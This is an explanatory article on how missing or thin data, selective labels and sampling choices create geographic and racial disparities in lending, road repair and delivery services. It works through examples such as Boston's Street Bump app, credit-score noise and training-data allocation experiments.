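# How gaps in data produce geographic and racial bias in lending, mapping and delivery services

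## What a representation gap is, and how it differs from a discriminatory rule

A representation gap exists when a dataset omits a group or place, or has too little information about it, relative to the population a system serves. Lenders rely on credit files, navigation services on surveyed roads and buildings, and delivery firms on addresses and past orders. Some of these services use a model that learns patterns from past examples (its training data) and applies them to new cases, while others use the records directly. Either way, gaps in the data can make a service work worse for a racial group or neighbourhood even if nobody wrote a rule that mentions race or place.

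The usual illustration of a representation gap is Street Bump, a phone app that the City of Boston began building in 2011. Drivers only had to leave their phone in a cupholder. When the car hit a bump, the phone's accelerometer, which senses movement, registered the jolt, and its GPS receiver recorded the location (The Boston Globe, 2012). According to the city's project page, *Street Bump*, the city collected the reports on a map and could then add a problem to its repair schedule. An algorithm filtered out false alarms, but repairs were based on the map, and no trained model chose among streets.

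A street gets few reports through a phone app if few smartphone owners drive along it, however bad its surface. A White House review of big data (2014) reported that the team behind Boston's Street Bump app noticed this problem before launch. Poor and elderly people were less likely to carry smartphones or download the app, so a public release could have steered repairs towards wealthier neighbourhoods. The city therefore gave the app first to its road inspectors, who cover all parts of Boston equally, and added the public's reports afterwards.

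People who retell the story often mention the risk but leave out the correction. The evidence for the correction is one interview with the app's former project manager, and the city's page says "everybody has a smartphone" without mentioning the coverage problem. Neither account includes a measured shortfall in repairs in any district. Street Bump is good evidence that this kind of gap can arise and that planners can prevent it, but it is not evidence that Boston's poorer streets lost repairs because of it.

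### Four forms of omission

In the simplest kind of representation gap, a person has no record at all. In *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, Lerman (2013) imagined a part-time restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey, who is paid in cash, pays his bus fare in cash and owns no phone, computer or car. A retailer that used card purchases and phone locations to choose sites for new shops would have no data on him, and might never open a shop near his home.

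A person's record can also contain too few details. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gave the example of employers who judge applicants by their college's reputation. A graduate of an obscure college may have every skill the job needs, but nothing in the file shows it. Some legally protected groups attend famous colleges at lower rates, so the employer makes more mistakes about them. The counterpart in lending is the thin file, a credit record with too few accounts or too short a history to predict repayment well.

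Outcomes can also be missing from the data. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it turned down would have. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be observed. Even a complete and accurate application form can't supply the missing outcomes.

Absence from the test set does a different kind of damage, because it hides the system's faults without changing the system. Suppose a company tests its address finder on 1,000 city addresses, gets 970 right and publishes an accuracy of 97%. That figure would be the same even if the tool failed on half of all rural addresses. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this evaluation bias. They report that about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely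 used to train image-recognition systems, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A developer who tested a system on unused pictures from the same collection would hardly notice if it failed on Indian scenes.

A group can have its fair share of a dataset and still have too few examples. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A perfect random sample of 400 would contain about 20 pregnant people, which is the right proportion but too few to learn much from. A representation gap is therefore a broader problem than a biased sample, and more careful random sampling will not always close it. Gaps are also normal. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that analysts seldom control how their data are collected and instead work with "found data",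 which somebody else gathered for another purpose without anyone checking that it reached every group.

### A working test for cause

Suresh and Guttag use a story about two engineers to distinguish a representation gap from problems that resemble it. One engineer builds a smile detector and finds that it misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects many more pictures of women, and the problem eases. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, based on ratings that human assessors gave earlier candidates, and it gives women lower scores. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes because the new examples have the same kind of ratings as the old ones.

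That suggests a working test for a representation gap, which is whether the disparity would shrink if someone supplied the missing data and left the procedure unchanged. It would for the smile detector, so the cause there was a representation gap. The colleague's problem was a poor choice of target, because he wanted to predict ability but trained the model to predict what assessors thought of people. A lender makes the same mistake if it wants to know who will repay but trains a model to imitate its loan officers' past approvals.

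Historical bias fails the test for another reason: no data are missing. It is unfairness in the world that shows up even in accurate and complete data. Suresh and Guttag note that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. A complete collection of photographs of those executives would therefore show almost entirely men. Likewise, if lenders once shut a community out of home ownership, its families may have less wealth today, and complete bank records will show that.

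A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for another, as a ZIP code can for race. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a firm that built tools to predict which employees would soon leave. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Evolv dropped it because the firm knew that where people live in the United States is closely linked to race. Collecting more data would only have made the estimate of that relationship more precise.

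When a firm applies an explicit rule, people's records hardly affect whether they are excluded. Under redlining, US banks drew boundaries around neighbourhoods, many of them Black, and refused to lend inside them, even to applicants with spotless credit. A firm that leaves out a district because serving it costs too much is also applying a rule, but for a commercial reason. Part of the dispute over Amazon's delivery areas is about which explanation fits.

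Real cases are messier than the engineers' story because causes overlap, as Suresh and Guttag say of their own categories. Barocas and Selbst mention employers whose files contain few members of some group because those employers used to reject them. Filling in those files might well shrink the disparity, so the immediate cause is a gap, but discrimination created the gap. The test identifies a mechanism but doesn't settle who is to blame. Complete data may also confirm a difference that people had attributed to missing data, or reveal a larger one.

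Filling a gap in data sometimes makes little difference because decision-makers pay little attention to the data they already have. Currier, Glaeser and Kreindler found that road roughness modestly predicted which roads New York City later resurfaced, but did not predict resurfacing in three other cities. If officials choose streets largely for other reasons, even a perfect map of bumps will do little to redirect their crews. Resurfacing is a bigger job than filling a pothole, so the finding does not settle what would have happened in Boston. But it does weaken the assumption, made in most tellings of the Street Bump story, that fewer reports lead to fewer repairs.

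For roads, a city can come close to running the test. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city government, compared residents' reports to the 311 service line with a street survey by computer vision, software that finds defects in images. In Jamaica Plain, an engaged and tech-savvy part of Boston, 311 reports had grown by 234%. The survey covers a street whether or not anyone there complains, so the defects that only the survey found give an idea of what the reports leave out. Data-Smart City Solutions does not claim that the survey is objective, but it still gives cities a check that lenders lack, since a lender can learn how rejected applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them.

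### How a gap between places becomes a gap between races

Residential segregation turns geographic gaps in data into racial ones. In an invented example, a city has two districts with 1,000 residents each, and it repairs every pothole on its map and no others.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White residents | 800 | 200 |
| Black residents | 200 | 800 |
| Potholes | 100 | 100 |
| Potholes on the map, and so repaired | 90 | 50 |

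Black and White neighbours within each district drive on the same streets and get the same service, but average service across the city differs by race. Of the White residents, 80% live where the city repairs 90% of potholes and 20% live where it repairs 50%, so their average repair rate is 82%. For Black residents the shares are reversed, and the average is 58%. The city has produced a racial gap of 24 percentage points without treating anyone differently by race.

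With two districts, the racial gap equals the difference in service between the districts multiplied by the difference between the shares of White and Black residents who live in the better-served one, which here is 40 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 24 points. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, the difference in shares would be zero and both groups would average 70%, although South would still have the worse roads. Under total segregation, the racial gap would be the full 40 points. If inspectors surveyed South until the map included 90 of its potholes, the racial gap would vanish with no change in the repair policy, which satisfies the working test.

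The calculation is the same whatever caused the difference between the districts. If the mayor had ordered crews to stop at 50 potholes in South, the racial gap would still be 24 points, so an investigator can't tell from the size of a racial disparity whether missing data produced it. Lending is more complicated because a credit file belongs to a person rather than a street. Two neighbours of different races can therefore have very different records, and a lending gap can exist inside a single neighbourhood.

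### Where the idea came from

The researcher Kate Crawford brought the problem to a wide audience in 2013, in articles for *Foreign Policy* and *Harvard Business Review*. Microsoft Research's *Exploring the Biases of Big Data* traces the *Harvard Business Review* article to a conference talk in which Crawford cautioned that data are never simply objective, because people create and shape them. Barocas's *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* quotes Crawford on "signal problems", areas of a dataset where "some citizens and communities are overlooked or underrepresented", and retells the Street Bump example. Barocas also links the problem to race, because legally protected groups live in larger numbers in the poorer areas that would send fewer reports. Other commentators at the time feared instead that a firm might guess people's race from their taste in music and use the guess to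 refuse them loans. Such a firm would be acting on prejudice, whereas poor districts can be under-reported without any prejudice on the part of whoever schedules the repairs.

Lerman's essay of the same year argued that big data suffers from the "nonrandom, systemic omission" of people on its margins, through poverty, geography or lifestyle. He was responding to enthusiasts who held that very large datasets can absorb their own errors. Random errors do tend to cancel out, but errors that all lean one way do not, however much data is collected. Lerman wrote more about poverty than about race, and observed that US constitutional law does not treat the poor as a protected class. He also thought the obvious remedy, gathering data from every race and class in proportion, was unworkable, because a collector would first have to find out each person's race and class and so would invade their privacy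 twice.

Barocas and Selbst (2016) applied the argument to discrimination law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In testimony the year before, they had distinguished past judgements tainted by prejudice from samples that under-count some groups, two faults that are both called "biased data". Suresh and Guttag later listed "representation bias" as one of six sources of harm and defined it relative to the people on whom a system will be used, so a dataset can be adequate for Boston and deficient for Indianapolis. Shahbazi and colleagues study the bias as a property of the dataset, whatever its later use. This makes it easier to measure, but the measurement alone cannot establish that anyone is worse served.

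### What the law asks, and what evidence can establish

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. In an employment disparate impact case, the plaintiff shows the uneven effect, the employer defends the practice as a business necessity, and the plaintiff may respond that a less discriminatory alternative exists. How far similar duties apply to lending or delivery depends on the statute. Barocas and Selbst thought disparate impact doctrine was better suited to models that are "not good enough", which may include models with a representation gap, than to accurate models that rely on a proxy for a protected trait.

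Showing that a service affects groups unevenly does not show why, and some kinds of evidence reveal more about the cause than others. Theory can establish that errors must rise for a thinly recorded group under stated assumptions, but not that a particular lender's data meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments come closest to the working test because a researcher changes who is in the training data and holds the rest fixed, though they usually use a research model and seldom one already in use on real people. Credit records can show who has no file and how well scores work for people with thin files, but not how people would have repaid loans they were never given. By comparing a map with the ground, a researcher can count exactly what is missing, but must find out separately whether anyone got a slower ambulance or a lost parcel as a result. Studies of delivery areas show who goes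 without the service but not why, since sparse order data, high costs and a manager's preference can all produce the same boundary. Telling these causes apart generally requires the company's own records.

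## Why missing data raises errors for the people missing from it

A model with few examples of a group has to estimate the group's patterns from a small sample, which can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose a lender has records of 20 borrowers from a rural county where the true default rate is 10%. There is about a 13% chance that four or more of them defaulted, and a lender that relied on those records would treat the county as at least twice as risky as it is. With 2,000 borrowers, an observed default rate that high is practically impossible. Chance can also make the county look safer than it is. Scarce data therefore makes predictions about a group less accurate, but not necessarily harsher. Whether people lose loans as a result depends on how the lender handles uncertain predictions.

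### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned this idea into a formula for the error a model makes on a group g:

error on group g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together. Only the group's own examples can reduce the σ² term, while examples from any group can reduce the τ² term. The floor, δ, is the error that remains however many examples of the same kind anyone collects. The exponents p and q set how quickly the two terms shrink as examples are added. With an exponent of 0.5, halving a term takes four times as many examples.

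Two extreme cases show what σ² and τ² measure. If a company trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data can't help, so τ² is zero. If group membership has no bearing on the prediction and the model reflects that correctly, an example from anyone is as useful as one from the group, so σ² is zero.

Lending is probably somewhere in between. Suppose extra income lowers the risk of default equally in two groups, but one group has a higher baseline risk because local jobs are less secure. A lender can use everyone's data to learn the effect of income, but only the group's own data to learn its baseline. For a simple linear model like this, Rolf and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of a group's error has one component that shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g and another in proportion to 1/n.

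In an example with p = q = 0.5, σ² = 2, τ² = 1, δ = 0.05 and a training set of 10,000, both groups have the same τ² term, 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and the same floor of 0.05. A group with 9,500 examples adds 2/√9,500, or about 0.02, for a total error of about 0.08, or eight mistakes in every 100 predictions. A group with 500 examples adds 2/√500, or about 0.09, for a total of about 0.15. The smaller group's error rate is nearly twice as high, although the groups differ only in how many examples they have. With 5,000 examples each, both would have an error of about 0.09.

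Suppose the smaller group's error floor is 0.12 instead of 0.05. With 500 examples, its error is about 0.22. Giving both groups equal shares of the data lowers that only to about 0.16, while the larger group's error is 0.09. The remaining gap of 0.07 is the difference between the two floors, so more examples of the same kind cannot close it.

The formula applies only above some minimum number of examples, because its predicted error becomes infinite as n_g approaches zero. It also assumes that adding data from other groups never raises a group's error. When Rolf and colleagues fitted it to real datasets, the exponents differed between groups, and a range of values fitted about equally well. The worked example shows how missing data can raise errors, but it does not forecast any particular lender's errors.

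### Too few people, or too little about each person

The size of the floor determines which remedy will work. Before Rolf and colleagues, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error into variance, bias and noise in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* Variance is the error that arises because a model's predictions change when it is trained on a different sample of the same size. Bias is the error of the typical prediction across such samples compared with the best possible one, and it is large when, for example, a developer fits a straight line to a curve. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded inputs don't fully determine the outcome.

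The gap in expected error between two groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise. More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new kinds of information reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, a developer can equalize their expected errors only by adding information or accepting a model that is worse than the best possible one.

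They also used an earlier version of the error formula, in which a group's error depended only on its own examples and a floor. Rolf and colleagues added the τ² term. In both versions, the terms that shrink with more data correspond roughly to variance, and the floor combines noise with any bias that more data would not remove.

Chen and colleagues' analysis shows that closing a representation gap can take two kinds of data. In a table with one row per person, a group may need more rows (more people) or more columns (more details about each person). A delivery firm with only 500 rural addresses can collect 5,000 more. But if people in a district find homes by landmarks, and the firm's records have no field for landmarks, drivers will keep getting lost there however many addresses the firm collects.

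A developer can get some idea of which problem it has by training on 500, 1,000 and then 2,000 of the group's examples and checking whether the error keeps falling. Chen and colleagues caution that the level at which the error will flatten out is harder to determine, because the part of the error that shrinks with more data tends to dominate the curve at practical sample sizes.

### How much of the data a minority should supply

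A developer who can collect only a fixed number of examples has to decide how to divide them among groups. The seemingly neutral choice, sampling in proportion to population, is not the most accurate under the error formula, even for the population as a whole.

Let γ_g be a group's share of the population and α_g its share of the training data (its allocation). The overall error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by γ_g. Suppose the groups differ only in size. Because the total n is fixed, the allocation doesn't affect the τ² term or the floor, so the developer only has to minimise the sum of γ_g·α_g^(−p) over the groups.

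At the best allocation, an extra example must be equally valuable in every group, since otherwise the developer could do better by swapping an example from one group for one from another. The value of an extra example from group g is proportional to γ_g·α_g^(−(p+1)). Setting this equal across groups gives Rolf and colleagues' result that α_g is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)).

With p = 0.5, the exponent 1/(p+1) is 2/3. For a minority that makes up 10% of the population, 0.1^(2/3) is about 0.215, and for the majority 0.9^(2/3) is about 0.932. The minority's best share of the sample is therefore 0.215/(0.215 + 0.932), or about 19%. This is more than 10% because each additional example from a group reduces error less than the one before. In a proportional sample, which has nine majority examples for every minority example, adding a minority example reduces the overall error three times as much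 as adding a majority example, even though only a tenth of the population benefits directly.

The next table applies the rule to the earlier example, with both floors at 0.05 and groups that make up 95% and 5% of the population.

| Allocation of 10,000 examples | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Error, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 9,500 and 500 | 0.081 | 0.149 | 0.084 |
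| Best overall: about 8,770 and 1,230 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Equal: 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

Moving from the proportional allocation to the one with the lowest overall error reduces the smaller group's error by more than three percentage points and raises the larger group's by less than a tenth of a point. A company that tracks only its overall error would see it fall from 0.084 to 0.083 and might reasonably conclude that the allocation hardly matters. Even with the lowest overall error, the smaller group's error is still higher than the larger group's, so a developer who wants equal errors has to shift the allocation further and accept a slightly higher overall error.

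If groups also differ in how much they depend on their own data, each group's best share of the examples is proportional to (γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). A 10% minority whose σ² is four times the majority's should make up about 37% of the examples. If its σ² is only a quarter of the majority's, it should make up about 8%, which is less than its share of the population. Over-sampling a minority is therefore a reasonable default, but not always the best allocation.

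A developer who can't collect more data may instead give the minority's existing examples more weight in training. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of the data, each of its examples gets a weight of ten. This gives the group the right influence on average, but it adds no new people. Any unusual record in the group also gets ten times the influence. Rolf and colleagues warn that weighting can make estimates erratic when a group is severely under-represented.

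### Thin records as noisy signals

Credit files can contain too little information about each person. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, treat a credit score as a noisy measure of an applicant's true creditworthiness, and these thin files are one reason for the noise. A lender that understands this will combine the score with what it knows about applicants in general.

Suppose true creditworthiness in each of two groups follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The score equals the true value plus a random error with standard deviation s. The lender's best estimate is an average of the score and the group mean, weighting each in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The score's precision is 1/s² and the group mean's is 1, so the score's weight is w = (1/s²)/(1/s² + 1).

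For a group with thick files and noise of s = 0.5, the precision of the score is 4 and w is 0.80. For a group with thin files and s = 1.1, the precision is about 0.83 and w is about 0.45. The noise is 2.2 times as large in the second group, the ratio Blattner and Nelson estimated for minority and non-minority mortgage applicants.

Two applicants with the same score of 1 get different estimates, 0.80 for the one with a thick file and 0.45 for the one with a thin file. If the lender approves everyone whose estimate is above 0.6, only the first applicant gets a loan. To be approved, an applicant needs a score above 0.75 with a thick file, or above 1.33 with a thin one.

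Because the lender pulls noisy scores towards the mean, its estimates are less spread out in the thin-file group. Their standard deviation is √w, which is 0.89 for thick files and 0.67 for thin ones. At a cutoff of 0.6 above the mean, the lender approves about 25% of the thick-file group and 19% of the thin-file group. The example assumes that the groups are equally creditworthy, with 27% of applicants in each truly above the cutoff. The lender wrongly refuses about a quarter of these qualified applicants in the thick-file group and more than half in the thin-file group.

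Thin files reduce approvals when lenders are selective and increase them when lenders approve most applicants. If the cutoff is 0.6 below the mean, the lender approves about 75% of the thick-file group and 81% of the thin-file group, because it assumes that someone with an uninformative file is close to average, and an average applicant is above the cutoff. In both situations, the lender makes the wrong decision on about 21% of people with thin files, compared with 12% of people with thick files.

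The lender can do this without knowing anyone's race, because it can see how many accounts a file contains. If it ignored file thickness and approved every score above 0.75, the thin-file group would do better at the selective lender, with approval rates of about 31% against 25%. Noisy scores are more spread out, so more of them exceed a high cutoff by luck. The lender would then find that its thin-file borrowers defaulted more often than their scores implied. The argument that thin files keep people from getting loans therefore depends on the lender adjusting for noise and setting its cutoff above the group's average.

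Adding more people with thin files to the training data would not solve this problem, because even a lender that knew exactly how thin files relate to default would still have only a thin file on each of these applicants. Blattner and Nelson call this "data bias", as distinct from flaws in the model, and found that re-weighting the training data barely affected it. A new source of information, such as a record of rent payments, would help. If that record were as noisy as the thin-file score but independent of it, the two precisions would add up to about 1.65. The combined weight would then rise from 0.45 to 0.62, and approvals at the higher cutoff from 19% to 22%.

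### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels, so it can have far fewer usable examples of one group than of another. If it receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 5,000 from one and 1,000 from the other, it will have five times as many outcomes for the first group. The approved applicants are also the ones the lender already considered safe, so their outcomes may be a poor guide to how other applicants would repay.

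*Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans and 337,277 were rejected. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. If LendingClub had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 89%, if every one had defaulted. The recorded outcomes cannot narrow that range without further assumptions. The range is as wide as the share of applicants rejected, so it is wider for any group that a lender rejects more often.

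Even the recorded inputs are not fully comparable. The amount on file for a rejected application is the full sum requested, but LendingClub's credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for an issued loan.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that an analyst can sometimes establish that a lender should replace its current rule, without making any assumptions about the missing outcomes. For particular measures of accuracy and fairness, this is possible when another rule would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

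Liu and colleagues need two assumptions to measure the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness exactly. Among applicants with identical recorded details, the approved and the rejected must be equally likely to repay, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if loan officers acted on something missing from the file, such as an impression from an interview. The second fails if the lender automatically refuses everyone below a fixed score. A real lender could plausibly do either, so there is reason to doubt any precise figure for how refused applicants would have repaid unless the lender can explain how it made its decisions.

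Fairness checks can go wrong in the same way. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal results among accepted applicants do not establish equal results among all applicants. One common measure compares groups by the approval rate among applicants who would repay. When calculated only from accepted applicants, it shows no gap, whatever the lender does. Suppose 100 people who would repay apply from each group, and the lender approves 80 from one group and 40 from the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points, but the lender can identify only the repayers it approved, so the measured approval rate is 100% in both groups.

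Lenders can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error in a group's measured repayment rate equals the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error for its rejected members. Suppose 80% of each group would repay, and the lender rejects 60% of one group and 30% of the other. If its predictions are 10 points too low for rejected people in both groups, it will measure repayment rates of 74% and 77%. This false gap appears even though the predictions are equally wrong about both groups, because the lender relies on them for twice the share of people in the first group.

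### How refusals keep a record thin

Selective labels create a feedback loop when a lender's decisions determine its future data. Someone who is refused credit builds no repayment history on that loan, so their next application may rest on the same thin file. In the noisy-signal example, about five independent readings with s = 1.1 match the precision of one reading with s = 0.5. If each loan adds one reading, four loans can raise an approved applicant's weight from 0.45 to 0.80, while a refused applicant's weight stays at 0.45.

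Blattner and Nelson suggest calling this process "credit score hysteresis", after "hysteresis", a term for effects that persist once their cause has gone. Unequal access to credit in one period can produce unequal information in the next, even if lenders have since stopped discriminating.

Lending to more people can hurt some of them, because a default damages their credit record. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a model of lending in which repayment raises a credit score, default lowers it and refusal leaves it unchanged. Someone with a low chance of repaying may therefore be better off refused. The cycle of refusal and missing data does most harm to people who would repay but whose files don't show it, since the lender would discover its mistake only by lending to them.

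Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lending market with similar rules, in which scores ran from 1 to 10. They tested four standard learning algorithms that could measure fairness only among approved applicants. Approval rates for applicants who would repay differed by 30 to 41 percentage points between groups under these algorithms, although three of the four were constrained to keep that gap small. Valdrighi and colleagues' own algorithm predicted the missing outcomes and approved more people whose prospects were uncertain. It reduced the gap to about 3 points but earned a lower reward, about 1,246 units compared with 1,625 for an algorithm designed only to maximize profit. These figures depend on the simulated market's invented rules. The failure of the three constrained algorithms is more general, because it follows from the proof that their measure of unfairness is always zero.

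A lender can learn something about applicants it refused from the records of similar people it approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates another market, in which a rejected applicant's chance of repaying could at first lie anywhere from 0 to 1. After 400 rounds, data on accepted applicants had narrowed the range to roughly 0.16 to 0.24 on average. This works only to the extent that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones. The lender can get direct evidence about people unlike anyone it has approved only by lending to some of them. If they default, the lender loses money and their credit scores may fall.

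### When absence does little harm

A group can be missing from the training data and still get good service. Suppose a delivery firm trains software to read addresses using examples from the north of a city, then uses it in the south. If people in both areas write a house number, a street and a ZIP code, the software may work equally well in the south. But it will probably fail in a rural district where people write a route and a box number.

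Leaving a group out of the data does little harm only if the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same across groups and the model represents the groups in the same way. The second condition is necessary because a model can make errors on inputs unlike any it has seen, even if that relation never changes. When both conditions hold, σ² is zero in Rolf and colleagues' formula.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version for models that developers train on one dataset and then adjust on another. Such a model converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and a final step turns those numbers into a yes or no. The paper compares the representations of two groups among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay. For any region of possible representations, each group has some chance of falling inside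 it, and ε is the largest difference between the two groups' chances over all regions and both outcomes. It ranges from 0, when the two groups' representations are indistinguishable for both outcomes, to 1, when they do not overlap for at least one outcome.

Under the theorem, when a developer changes the groups' shares in the second dataset, each group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε plus the change in accuracy for the whole population. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on people who would repay and people who would default. If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, neither group's accuracy can change by more than seven points.

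The final step marks out a region of representations and outputs yes for any that fall inside it. Each group's chance of falling in that region is within ε of the whole population's chance, so its accuracy is within ε of overall accuracy. This holds both before and after the change in shares, which gives the 2ε. Overall accuracy may also have changed in between.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the effect, so when ε is large, a group's share of the data may or may not matter. The proof also assumes that the representation stays fixed while the developer adjusts the final step, but Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments where the whole model could change.

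ε is also hard to measure. Small samples tend to make groups look more different than they are, so the less data a group has, the harder it is to show that its absence is harmless. Alloula and colleagues estimated the distance separately for each number in the representation and averaged the results, which can miss differences that appear only when several numbers are considered together.

Thin credit files are unlikely to meet the condition. Among people who would repay, only those with thick files have years of recorded payments, so a model that uses payment history will tend to represent them differently from those with thin files. A lender also needs to know whether applicants repaid to calculate ε, and it knows this only for the applicants it approved.

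## Experiments that change who is in the training data

A model may make more mistakes about one group because it was trained on few examples of that group, because the group's cases are harder, or because their labels are less reliable. To isolate the first cause, researchers train the same kind of model many times. They keep the size of the training set fixed, vary the share that comes from the group, and measure each model's errors on the same test cases.

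Rolf and colleagues varied the share of older patients in training sets drawn from ISIC, a collection of skin photographs for training cancer detectors. Each training set had 4,092 photographs, and the share from patients aged 55 and over took 25 values from 0% to 100%. Of the lesions from these older patients, 31% were malignant, compared with 8% of those from younger patients, so a detector's accuracy could differ between the groups for medical reasons alone. But the test photographs were equally hard at every share, so any steady change in the error on older patients came from the training data. The researchers drew ten random training sets at each share to measure how much of the variation was due to chance.

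Because the size of the training set is fixed, each older patient added displaces a younger one. The experiment measures how much more a group gains from its own examples than from other people's, which the σ² term in the error formula describes. It doesn't measure what a developer would gain by keeping all the existing data and collecting more.

### What a larger share was worth

Rolf and colleagues used five datasets. The last column of the table shows how much the σ² term falls for the first group named when that group has five times as many examples, based on the exponents they fitted.

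| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Training examples | Fall in σ² term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing pictured travels by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 | 53% |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 4,092 | 28% |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns an online course certificate | At most secondary education, more | 3,897 | 20% |
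| Goodreads | The star rating that goes with a book review | History, fantasy | 50,000 | 11% |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 | 3% |

Because the fitted exponents are so uncertain, these percentages are better for ranking the datasets than for predicting anyone's error.

In CIFAR-4, the cleanest test, the model sorts images of animals and vehicles by whether the subject travels by air. Half of each group does, so changing the groups' shares of the training data doesn't change the mix of labels, whereas in ISIC it does. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. Vehicle images did almost nothing to help the model classify animals, so its error on animals depended mainly on the number of animal images and fell by about half when there were five times as many.

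In ISIC, overall error rose sharply once fewer than 20% of the photographs were of older patients. Photographs of older patients also reduced error for younger patients, but the reverse effect was small.

The groups' shares had less effect on overall error in the other three datasets. For Adult, which comes from 1994 US census records, and for Mooc, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from a particular group once that group had at least 50. In Adult, the fitted estimate was that adding more men could not reduce the error for men below about 16%.

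When Rolf and colleagues included each person's sex as an input to the Adult model, it performed even worse for groups that made up a very small share of the training data, probably because it was then fitting separate patterns for them from a handful of people.

Adding training data can make a model perform worse. In a larger version of ISIC, one study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training photographs, and every lesion in SONIC was benign. Rolf and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen malignant lesion as riskier than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Removing SONIC from the training data raised the AUC on the other studies' photographs from 0.890 to 0.905.

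### Reweighting, worst-group training and better data

A developer who has to use an unbalanced dataset can give a scarce group's examples more weight (reweighting) or use worst-group training, which repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce whichever group's error is highest. Rolf and colleagues tried reweighting on all five datasets and worst-group training on the two image datasets.

On images, worst-group training reduced the groups' errors more than reweighting did. It sometimes reduced overall error too, for example when less than 20% of the skin photographs came from older patients. Reweighting had little effect on Mooc and Adult and increased errors on Goodreads. Both methods helped most when a group was almost absent from the training set, and less as the set approached the best mix. Neither improved accuracy as much as starting with a well-balanced dataset.

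Weighting can make estimates less precise. In the earlier example, a group has 10% of the population but 1% of the data. Suppose a developer estimates a model's overall error from 1,000 weighted examples, and errors vary equally in both groups. The estimate's variance is about 1.8 times what it would be if the examples matched the population's proportions, so the developer would need about 1,800 weighted examples to match the precision of 1,000 proportional ones. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights are already close to the best ones, some other mix of examples gives the same estimate on average with less variance.

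Equal shares of data from each group may not be the best balance. Rolf and colleagues simulated a developer who starts with 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each of two genres, history and fantasy, fits the error formula to them, and uses it to choose the mix for a larger dataset. The developer tries to minimize error for the worse-served genre. On average, that error was lower with the chosen mix than with equal shares or population shares, and overall error was no higher. History accounts for 38% of the reviews in the two genres, but in hindsight its best share was between 1% and 7%, depending on the size of the new dataset, because ratings of fantasy books were harder to predict.

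Any single run of the pilot was much less reliable. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for history ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten trials. A lender that ran a pilot of this size could easily focus on the wrong group.

### Groups that lose nothing when left out

Alloula and colleagues asked why a group's share of the training data affects model performance for some groups but not others. They used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments. For each one, they trained a model on a random sample, then continued training it on eleven datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for up to eleven ways of dividing the same data into two groups, such as by patients' sex or the position of the X-ray machine.

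They summarized each result as a slope. A slope of 0.1 means that accuracy on a group rises by about ten percentage points as the group's share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%. On the real-world datasets, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows selected results from the experiments in which training could change the whole model.

| Dataset | How the data were divided | Accuracy slope |
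|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | Source of the image | 0.129 |
| Online comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.094 |
| Skin photographs | Sex of the patient | 0.058 |
| Online comments | Mentions race or not | 0.037 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or lateral view | 0.034 |
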